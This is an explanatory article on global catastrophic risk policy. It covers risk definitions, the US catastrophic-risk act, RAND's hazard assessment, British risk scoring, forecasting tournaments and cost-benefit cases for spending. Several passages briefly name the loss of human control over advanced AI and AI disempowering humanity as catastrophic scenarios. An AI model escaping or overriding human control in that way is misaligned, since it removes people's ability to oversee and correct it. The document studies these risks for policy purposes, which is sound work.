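# Global catastrophic risk policy: the risks, the interventions and the organisations

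## What counts as a global catastrophic risk, and what policy on it covers

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, a natural or engineered pandemic, the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a large asteroid impact, and harvest failures on several continents at once. Policy on these risks consists of the laws, budgets, treaties and emergency plans that governments and international bodies use to try to prevent such events or help people survive them. It draws on disaster management, arms control and public health, and some of its supporters also use moral arguments about future generations.

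*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) gives practical reasons for grouping dangers as different as asteroids and viruses. A large impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, so a government can study their consequences together. Many kinds of disaster would also do much of their damage indirectly, through the breakdown of social order. Money and attention are limited, and a government that looks at each danger alone may spend everything on whichever one the public fears that year. It may also adopt a precaution against one risk that makes another worse.

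### Definitions and thresholds

Bostrom and Cirkovic used the term "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They did not count a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake. They did count one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes untouched. They saw no need to set an exact threshold between these two levels.

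The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy started in 2012, describes a far higher threshold in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*. It notes that no precise definition is generally agreed, but that people have sometimes drawn the line at an event that would kill or seriously harm more than 10% of humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by the Cambridge scholar ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), treats 10% as the foundation's own threshold, which is a little firmer than the foundation's wording.

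The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (GCRMA), now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), the term covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act's definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" is looser. Read literally, it includes a threat that could destroy critical infrastructure, even if the harm stays within one country.

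Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic define them as risks that threaten either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic fall in its quality of life. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it. American law uses a narrower definition that covers only human extinction. Extinction would take far more than a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that an event would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment that people inhabit, and leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. He cites one modelling team's estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill more than 5 billion people (another team expects much less soot and milder effects), but he still thinks such a war is unlikely to end the species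 directly.

The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how much the thresholds differ. Estimates of the death toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million, or 1 to 5% of everyone then alive. Even the lowest estimate makes it a global catastrophe on Bostrom and Cirkovic's scale, and they list it as one. On deaths alone, it falls short of the 10% threshold, which would have been nearly 200 million in a world of somewhat under 2 billion people, about twice the highest estimate. The foundation's definition also counts people "seriously harmed", so including severe cases among the survivors might bring the total above 10%. The US statute's test can't be settled by calculation. One reader could argue that states and economies carried on and civilisation suffered no setback, while another could argue that tens of millions of deaths on several continents are significant harm by any reading. Officials don't have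 to settle this to plan for future pandemics, because Congress named severe global pandemics as an example of a threat.

With about 8 billion people alive today, 10% means 800 million deaths, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure. A repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic in the same proportions would kill between 80 and 400 million people, which is still below the 10% threshold. The choice of threshold also determines how many past events analysts can study. Bostrom and Cirkovic's includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and both world wars, so an analyst can at least begin to estimate how often such events happen. Hardly any event in modern history reaches 10%, and human extinction has never happened.

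### Where policy can act

Disaster planners split a risk into three parts, because a hazard does harm only where it meets people and systems it can hurt. The *hazard* is the damaging event, such as an eruption that dims sunlight for several years. *Vulnerability* is the weakness that lets the event do harm, such as a food system that depends on each year's sunlight and has modest reserves. *Exposure* is the people and systems the event can reach, including cities thousands of kilometres from the volcano that live on imported grain. Governments cannot stop the eruption, but they can store food or arrange for crops and factories that would keep producing in reduced sunlight.

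*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a framework from a 2016 conference in Cambridge, sorts scenarios by the critical systems they affect, by how the damage spreads globally, and by the failures of prevention and mitigation that allow it. Spread merits its own category because a local event needs a channel to become global, such as air travel for a virus or grain markets for a failed harvest. Governments can sometimes close that channel even when they can do nothing about the event itself.

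Estimates of natural risk based on the past can miss how vulnerable people are today. Researchers used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the risk researcher Seth Baum objected that this estimate leaves out how the old hazards would interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Volcanoes are no worse than they were, but an eruption could now disrupt power grids and container shipping, which early humans did not depend on.

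Governments can act at four stages: prevention, preparation, response and recovery. For an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean that makers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers. Preparation means stockpiles, laboratories and rehearsed plans, which need funding before anyone is ill. Response means containing the outbreak and distributing vaccines while the disease spreads. Recovery means restoring hospitals, supply chains and schools.

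Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the work differently because their subject is extinction. They ask how a disaster starts to do damage, how it reaches global scale, and how it reaches everyone, and they match these questions with three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. Preparation isn't a separate layer, though response and resilience both depend on it. Recovery isn't a layer either, because extinction would leave nobody to recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic concluded that policy on existential risks has to be proactive, since nobody would get to learn from the first failure.

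### Three lists of risks

These definitions are loose enough to allow quite different lists of risks. The American act gives examples in its definition of threats. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on five risks. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, which pools donations and makes grants, has a third list.

| Risk | U.S. Code | Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Founders Pledge |
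|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes, under weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes, if severe and global | Biological weapons only | Yes, natural and engineered |
| Climate change | "Sudden and severe" changes | Yes | In a separate fund |
| Ecological collapse | No | Yes | No |
| AI | Within "emerging technologies" | In military decision-making | Yes, advanced AI and military technology |
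| Great-power war | No | No separate chapter | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes, with comets | Yes | No |
| Supervolcanoes | Yes | No | No |

Much of the variation comes from the lists' different purposes. Congress wrote its list to instruct the Department of Homeland Security, which has to protect civilians whatever the cause of a disaster, so it includes both natural and man-made hazards. The act gives these as examples and asks the department for a comprehensive list that includes even very unlikely threats. Founders Pledge chooses causes for donors and looks for work that other funders neglect. It says scientists tracked the large asteroids and comets near Earth around the turn of the millennium, which leaves less for a private donor to add, and it has a separate fund for climate change. It also implies a high threshold by describing global catastrophic risks as able to kill hundreds of millions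 or even billions of people.

The Global Challenges Foundation wants stronger global governance, and the risks it chooses lean towards problems that states would have to settle jointly. Its earlier *12 Risks with infinite impact* described the foundation's particular concerns as climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, but also covered risks such as nanotechnology and bad global governance. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* had different chapters, but still included one on pandemics and one on supervolcanic eruptions. The 2026 report has neither. Pandemics are still among the most pressing examples on the foundation's general page, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so their omission from the report doesn't show that the foundation now considers them unimportant.

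Researchers disagree more about the substance of ecological collapse than about any other risk on the list. David Obura, who chairs the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, argues in the 2026 report that it matters more for human existence than short-term economic or financial concerns. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a literature survey by Kareiva and Carranza that found growing scepticism about the evidence linking biodiversity loss to an existential risk for humans. Kareiva and Carranza think civilisation would survive except in unlikely circumstances, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. The two positions are compatible, because failing ecosystems could plausibly do serious damage to human well-being worldwide, which is enough to meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition, without causing extinction. Nobody has traced a direct path from that damage to extinction, so someone who ranks risks by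 the chance of extinction will put ecological collapse near the bottom.

The lists also differ on AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three ways it might lead to catastrophe. People could use it to wage war or escalate a conflict, it could speed up dangerous science beyond anyone's ability to govern it, or developers could lose control of a highly capable system. The foundation's 2026 chapter covers the military route, which fits its hope for binding rules between states. In the foreword, Jens Orback, the foundation's strategic advisor, calls for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge lists advanced AI as a whole and adds frontier military technologies.

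Great-power war is absent from the other two lists mainly because it is a cause of other entries. A war between major powers could stay conventional and still kill millions, but most of the fear about it concerns nuclear or biological weapons. The foundation covers escalation between nuclear-armed states in its weapons chapter. The separate heading is useful to a grant-maker because donors can afford to fund talks between experts from rival countries. In October 2026 Founders Pledge recorded a grant of $80,000 for scenario discussions and exercises, with Chinese and Russian themes, on how conflict in space could escalate to nuclear use.

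### Why governments underinvest

Economists call protection against a global catastrophe a global public good because everyone benefits, whoever pays. If a country with 4% of the world's population funds a programme that averts a billion deaths, spread in proportion to population, it bears the whole cost, but only 40 million of the people saved are its own. Every other government has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. People not yet born would also benefit, but they can't vote or contribute. Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues (2017), in *Existential Risk*, therefore treat this protection as a collective action problem that calls for shared political will and more international capacity.

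Short terms of office further weaken politicians' incentive to prevent disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a politician with a four-year term has about a 96% chance of leaving office before it happens. Spending on prevention counts against this year's budget, and if it works, there is no visible result. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, found similar problems when they interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and companies. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to secure steady funding from year to year. A health security official at the United Nations said that finance ministries ask what return preparedness brings, and that budget officials have no standard definition of preparedness.

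Lack of precedent is another handicap, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how often it has happened. Several interviewees described governments as reactive. In late 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the epidemiologist predicted that the world would treat pandemic preparedness like homeland security, which the United States rethought only after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

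Governments also split responsibility for these risks between departments. Health departments handle disease, defence ministries handle weapons, and space agencies look for asteroids, so a danger that crosses these lines can end up with nobody in charge. The American act shows how widely the work is spread, since it requires the homeland security secretary to coordinate with senior representatives from sixteen groups of offices, from the Treasury to the geological survey, when assessing global catastrophic risk. International talks are divided in a similar way. In the foundation's 2026 report, the arms control researcher Wilfred Wan complains that diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space in separate forums with little contact between them, although a crisis could involve all three.

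If these obstacles come from elections and rivalry between states, reformers can overcome them only through large political changes. Nathan and Hyams found some support for a more hopeful explanation, that officials often neglect the topic because they are overstretched. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another described persuading a senior congressional staffer to slightly change the wording of a directive, which sent a significant sum to relevant research even though the member of Congress hardly cared about the issue. Nathan and Hyams conducted sixteen interviews, arranged through personal contacts, so they cannot tell how common either kind of obstacle is and claim only to describe the attitudes that exist. Their interviewees also saw economic and strategic competition between states as an obstacle, but offered no remedy for it.

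### A short history of the field

The attempt to treat many catastrophes as one policy problem is recent, although warnings about nuclear war are as old as the bomb. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge and legal scholar, grouped together events that could cause ruin worldwide and argued on cost-benefit grounds that they deserved special attention. He also gave reasons why so little was being done, including the psychology of unlikely disasters and the lack of a central world authority. Oxford University Press published Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* in July 2008, with contributions from 25 experts and a chapter by Posner on public policy. Dedicated institutes followed, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in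 2014.

Governments took small steps at first. The British chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014 had a chapter on existential risk, and the Finnish government sponsored the report by Farquhar and colleagues. COVID-19 arrived while Nathan and Hyams were still conducting interviews. A British research policy official told them that the pandemic had stress-tested the country's whole system, and admitted that the same answer would not have included pandemics a year earlier. The GCRMA, which became law on 23 December 2022, gave the secretary of homeland security one year to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, and required a new one every ten years.

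## How governments assess catastrophic risks

Under Section 822 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security and the administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, are in charge of the American assessment. They must work with sixteen groups of offices, including the president's national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Science Foundation, and can add any "other stakeholders" they consider appropriate. The list also includes the U.S. Agency for International Development, which closed in 2025. Section 823 also requires the secretary to regularly consult outside experts on each threat that the act names and share what they say with the other departments.

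Section 823 also specifies what the report to Congress must contain. The secretary must give expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The secretary must also give both estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible". It is odd that this proviso applies only to individual threats, because estimating the cumulative risk requires some view of each threat. The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next 10 years and explain why. It must list potential threats, however unlikely, explain them to lay readers, describe the assessment's limitations, and propose better methods and any new laws.

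Four congressional committees receive the report, which was first due by 23 December 2023. In *Global Existential Risks*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke calls for an update every year or two rather than every ten years. A ten-year interval is short enough for supervolcanoes, whose behaviour hardly changes over a human lifetime, but AI or relations between nuclear powers could be unrecognisable by the second report.

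### The RAND assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. The centre produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). The RAND team describe the work as informing FEMA's response to the act and warn that their results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy, although Pielke and others have treated it as the government's own assessment. It is unclear whether the department has also sent Congress its own report, and Section 823 does not require it to publish one.

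The team searched research databases and reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards. These are the examples listed in the act, except that the team narrowed "emerging technologies" to AI and placed synthetic biology under pandemics. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that other catastrophic risks exist or could emerge. For instance, they use a severe solar storm as a worked example of how to manage a risk, with options such as spare transformers and small local power grids, but they do not assess its risk separately.

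For each hazard they considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, estimated to the nearest power of ten; damage to the ecosystems that people depend on; disruption of economies and governments; and loss of "human capability", which covers things like bodily health and control over one's surroundings. They went beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt. The table gives their main findings.

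| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions about safety and use | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or disempower humanity | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet impact | About 30 m across: every 100 years. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 m: every 10 million years | Devastation of an area the size of a city, of a country, or of the whole globe; the largest could cause extinction | Geological record of past impacts; astronomical observations |
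| Nuclear war | Estimates for the 21st century run from negligible to more than 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths and billions of indirect ones; ecological damage could cause extinction | Good on direct effects; weaker on indirect ones, though better than for many other catastrophes |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems, then slower growth | Robust temperature predictions for the near term; much less certainty about later decades and tipping points |
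| Pandemic | No figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood, while science may lower the severity | Mass illness and death; economic and social disruption | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcano | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then social instability and deaths | Clear evidence that supereruptions happen; limited knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |

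In their 10-year forecast, Willis and colleagues expect global catastrophic risk as a whole to grow. They think the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes will stay level or fall, and that human activity is increasing the other four risks, although they can't say with any confidence by how much AI risk will grow. The act requires this forecast "both qualitatively and quantitatively", but their summary gives only a qualitative one.

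### From yearly odds to a 30-year risk

Geologists and astronomers usually give a yearly chance or an average interval, so an official who wants the act's 30-year figure has to convert. Call the chance of the event in any one year p. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − p, and if the years are independent, the chance of getting through thirty of them is (1 − p)^30. The chance of at least one event in that time is therefore:

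1 − (1 − p)^30

Over 30 years, the chance of at least one supereruption is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500, if the annual probability is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of at least one impact by a 30-metre asteroid is about 26% if the annual probability is 1 in 100. Multiplying that annual probability by 30 would give 30%, which is too high because it counts a period with two impacts twice.

An asteroid of the size that the 26% refers to would devastate an area about as large as a city, and most of the Earth's surface is ocean or thinly populated, so the 26% is not the chance of a global catastrophe. On RAND's figures, only the three-kilometre objects would devastate the whole globe, and the chance of one hitting within 30 years is about 3 in a million. A supereruption is several hundred times more likely, although RAND is less sure of its global effects.

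These results are only as reliable as the yearly figures behind them. Willis and colleagues report that geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, most of them from the past 50 million years. Counting only these gives roughly one every million years, about a seventieth of the rate in the table. But erosion and burial destroy the traces of old eruptions, so 47 is a minimum and any estimate depends on how the analyst allows for the missing ones. The latest known supereruption, at Taupō in New Zealand, happened 26,000 years ago. This doesn't mean another is overdue, because at a rate of one every 15,000 years there is about an 18% chance of a gap at least that long.

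The formula also assumes that p stays the same every year. That is reasonable for volcanoes but not for nuclear war, where, as the RAND team point out, a few leaders can change the risk quickly. If the risk were spread evenly, an 80% chance over a century would mean about 38% over 30 years, while the lowest estimates would still be negligible, and so wide a range is very little help to Congress.

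### Why RAND gave so few probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected some readers to look for probabilities, but did not make them central. One of their two main reasons is the lack of evidence. AI is entirely new as a source of catastrophe, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could produce rapid and extreme climate change. Analysts who lack data sometimes use structured elicitation, questioning experts by a set procedure and combining their answers. The team think this would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. They say that, for the foreseeable future, they would have low confidence in probabilities for such risks, whatever the source.

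Their other reason is that the six hazards come from very different processes. The evidence for an asteroid's orbit, for example, is nothing like the evidence for a decision to launch missiles. People usually multiply probability by consequence to rank risks, but the team write that ranking these hazards this way "would submerge more information than it would reveal". So they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it might unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. This is called a storyline approach. It shows which links in a chain of events researchers understand, which they don't, and where someone could interrupt it.

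The team also distinguish between uncertainty that research can reduce and uncertainty about things nobody can know. Astronomers can find more asteroids and calculate their orbits, but experts can only guess at how likely a nuclear war is. (They call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic, which is roughly the reverse of the usual terms.)

This caution is reasonable for individual threats, where the act allows it, but it fits less well with the demand for a cumulative 30-year estimate, which has no such proviso. An official who divides a budget between pandemics and volcanoes is acting on some view of how likely each is, and others can't criticise that view unless it is written down. A wide range with the reasons attached would have been more useful than no figure, though the team could fairly reply that people tend to remember the number and forget the range.

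### The dispute over climate change

RAND's assessment does not rank the hazards overall, so readers have had to infer how serious RAND thinks each one is. They have argued most about climate change, which the US president and several federal agencies had called an existential threat. Pielke reads the assessment as rejecting that view, and he welcomes that conclusion because he worries that concern about climate overshadows other dangers.

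He quotes several passages from the climate chapter in support. According to one, any single mechanism of climate harm could devastate a region and still not amount to a global catastrophe. Another gives the death of 25% of the population, about 2 billion people, as a possible threshold for a catastrophic health risk. The RAND team found no published study suggesting that a single event could kill that many people, and no evidence that climate change could do so indirectly, for example through a collapse of the world's food supply. They thought even a century of climate-related deaths would fall short of the threshold. They also wrote that social movements' claims about climate risk are "not necessarily grounded in objective assessment".

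Pielke's case is strong for extinction, which is all that "existential" means in the American act, but weaker for global catastrophe. RAND's summary describes warming of more than 4°C as unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Its probability of "less than 1%" is not obviously small in a field where supereruptions get a chapter at 0.2% over 30 years. The 25% threshold is also extreme, at two and a half times the 10% that the Global Challenges Foundation mentions and two hundred times Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million deaths. RAND itself calls the threshold a very high bar, and argues elsewhere that deaths alone are not enough to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A finding about any one mechanism also doesn't rule out a catastrophe from several at once, such as failed harvests together with a war and mass migration.

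Kemp and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected the worst climate outcomes. If they are right, the lack of a study showing mass death is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because few people have looked. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a disaster leads to the collapse of civilisation, but they warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Pielke wants evidence of a route to catastrophe before governments use the word, while Kemp and colleagues think the stakes justify studying the worst cases before such evidence exists.

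### The British method

British officials score every risk for both likelihood and impact, which RAND declined to do. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition covered 89 risks, and a new edition followed in January 2025. Later that year, a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered slower problems, including some of the dangers from AI.

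For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they consider plausible after discounting highly unlikely variations. They then estimate the chance of that scenario happening, over two years for attacks and other malicious acts and over five years for accidents and natural hazards. The likelihood scale has five bands, from under 0.2% to above 25%. The impact scale also has five levels and covers deaths, economic cost and disruption to services. Officials use the two scores to plot the risk on a grid.

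The grid works well for floods and power cuts but much less well for global catastrophes. The top level for deaths begins at just over 1,000, so the 2023 register's pandemic scenario, which could kill up to 840,000 people in Britain, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,100. The lowest likelihood band is also too broad. A supereruption has a chance of about 0.03% in five years, and would share that band with events six times as likely. The worst-case rule may also exclude the most extreme scenarios before anyone scores them, because these are usually the highly unlikely variations.

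In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2023) criticise governments for leaving almost all of the largest risks out of national risk assessments and for not explaining or justifying the assumptions behind their rankings. Using a sample set of risks, they showed how the ranking changes with the time horizon, the choice of scenario, the rule for making decisions and the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one. On the British scale, for example, the chance of a 30-metre asteroid hitting somewhere on Earth would fall in the middle band over five years (4.9%) and in the top band over 30 years (26%).

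Boyd and Wilson then discounted future harm heavily and counted only people alive at the time, which should have made global catastrophes look less important. The risks were still far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest. That result depends on probability estimates of the kind RAND distrusts, but Boyd and Wilson treat the uncertainty as a reason for more openness. They want governments to discuss their assumptions with experts and the public before ranking risks, and they propose an interactive public tool for doing so.

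A House of Lords committee on risk planning had reached some of the same conclusions in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It criticised the secrecy of the British assessment, its short time horizon and its weak treatment of disasters that set off other disasters. It also recommended a government chief risk officer to lead a new office for preparedness and resilience.

The government responded in 2022 and adopted some of these ideas. It lengthened the horizon for non-malicious risks from two years to five, and published much more of the classified assessment in the 2023 register than in earlier editions. Ministers did not appoint a chief risk officer, but their resilience framework of December 2022 created a Head of Resilience. The five-year horizon is more useful to planners deciding what to stockpile, but it is still too short to give much weight to an event that happens once in several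 centuries.

### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament is another way to estimate risks when there is little or no record of past events. The organisers put precise questions to many people, have them debate their answers, and reward accuracy. The best-known tournament on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 (Karger, Rosenberg et al., *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments on shorter-term questions, and 80 experts, most of whom specialised in one of the risks.

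Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in teams, first with members of their own group and later in mixed teams, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon enough to reward their accuracy, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For some longer-term questions, they asked participants to predict other skilled forecasters' answers. They also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

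The figures are median forecasts for the period to 2100. "Catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. In rows that name a particular risk, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
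| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. Their figure was twice as high for a nuclear catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction from AI. Months of debate, with money at stake, did little to close the gap. The experts may know things that the superforecasters don't. People who already fear a risk may also be more likely to become specialists in it.

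The AI figures support RAND's doubts about elicitation for new risks. The nuclear figures are more encouraging, because two groups with different habits of thought arrived at 4% and 8%. These are not directly comparable with the range that Willis and colleagues found in the literature, from negligible to over 80%, which is for any nuclear war and not only one that kills a tenth of humanity. Even so, the tournament suggests that a well-defined question and a common procedure can bring estimates closer together for at least some of the six hazards. An agency could run such an exercise to meet the act's requirement for "expert estimates", and publish both groups' numbers where they disagree.

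In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found little overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July. This counts against the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress, which was one of their reasons for worrying less. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since AI could progress quickly without humans losing control of it. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so a government can't resolve the eightfold gap by trusting whoever has forecast best so far.

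## How proposals are compared

People who work on catastrophic risk mean different things when they call a proposal "promising". Donors usually mean that an extra dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. Government economists mean that its benefits exceed its costs. Analysts who distrust the probabilities behind both judgements prefer plans that would work tolerably well in many possible futures.

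### The funders' test

Many donors in this field choose problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much harm a problem could do. Tractability is how much of it people could solve with more effort. Neglectedness is how little money and attention it already receives, which matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually take the easiest and most useful tasks. In one common version, the donor multiplies three quantities:

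good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable, but one receives $10 million a year and the other $1 billion. An extra $1 million raises the smaller budget by 10% and the larger by 0.1%, so it does 100 times as much good on the neglected problem.

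Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to judge. In 2014, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published a short review of global catastrophic risks, based mainly on conversations with two researchers. It asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations that worked on these risks as a whole, but it had no good sense of which interventions would be most effective or how extra money would reduce the risks. A problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, so low spending alone does not make it a good cause.

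Founders Pledge lists further criteria for choosing individual grants. One is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would happen without it. A project that another donor would have paid for anyway does badly on this test. The fund also tries to avoid information hazards, which are facts that could help someone do harm, such as which mutations would make a virus deadlier. It considers timing too, because research on laboratory safety is more useful to legislators before they vote on a bill than afterwards. Some of its grants are "hits-based" bets, which may well fail but would help many people if they succeeded. A few failed grants are therefore weak evidence about the fund's judgement.

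### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments often compare policies by putting a money value on their benefits. For a policy that makes a mass-casualty event less likely, the basic formula is:

benefit = reduction in probability × deaths averted if the event would have happened × value of a statistical life

The first two terms give the expected number of lives saved. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, compares hazards by expected harm in the same way. A hazard with a 50% chance of killing 100 people in a year has an expected harm of 50 deaths.

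Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, so it is not the price of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that American agencies rely mainly on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

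In an invented example, an event would kill 34 million Americans, about a tenth of the population, and a programme would cut the chance of it by 1 in 100,000. The programme would save an expected 340 lives. At $10 million a life, they are worth $3.4 billion, so the programme would easily pass a cost-benefit test if it cost $1 billion.

If the analysts overestimated the risk tenfold, and it was really 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, removing a tenth of it would lower the risk by only 1 in a million and save 34 expected lives. The benefit would fall to $340 million, about a third of the programme's cost. Because the benefit is proportional to the probability, an analyst who is unsure of the probability can instead calculate how much the programme must reduce the risk to break even. In this example, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 340,000, and officials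 can discuss whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact figure.

This simple version counts only deaths in one country, so it leaves out economic damage, deaths abroad and people not yet born. It also treats 34 million deaths in one disaster as no worse than 34 million separate deaths.

### The case for spending more

Many of the best-known arguments for reducing catastrophic risk come from longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well. They point out that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good future lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on reducing these risks than there is now, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

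They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next 100 years, they borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

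Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, an early-warning network for new pathogens, arms control diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year, to $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, a share worth $517 billion.

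They consider these assumptions too cautious. The table compares the cautious assumptions with those they find more realistic. The last row shows the result if the package reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as they expect.

| | Cautious assumptions | More realistic, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
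| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |
| Benefit per dollar if the reduction is ten times smaller | $0.16 | $2 |

The size of the reduction is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it. Their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points would mean removing more than a quarter of the decade's risk. The risk itself may also be lower than they assume. The superforecasters' figures for the same three sources in the 2022 tournament combine to less than 1% a decade, even with a much lower threshold for a catastrophe.

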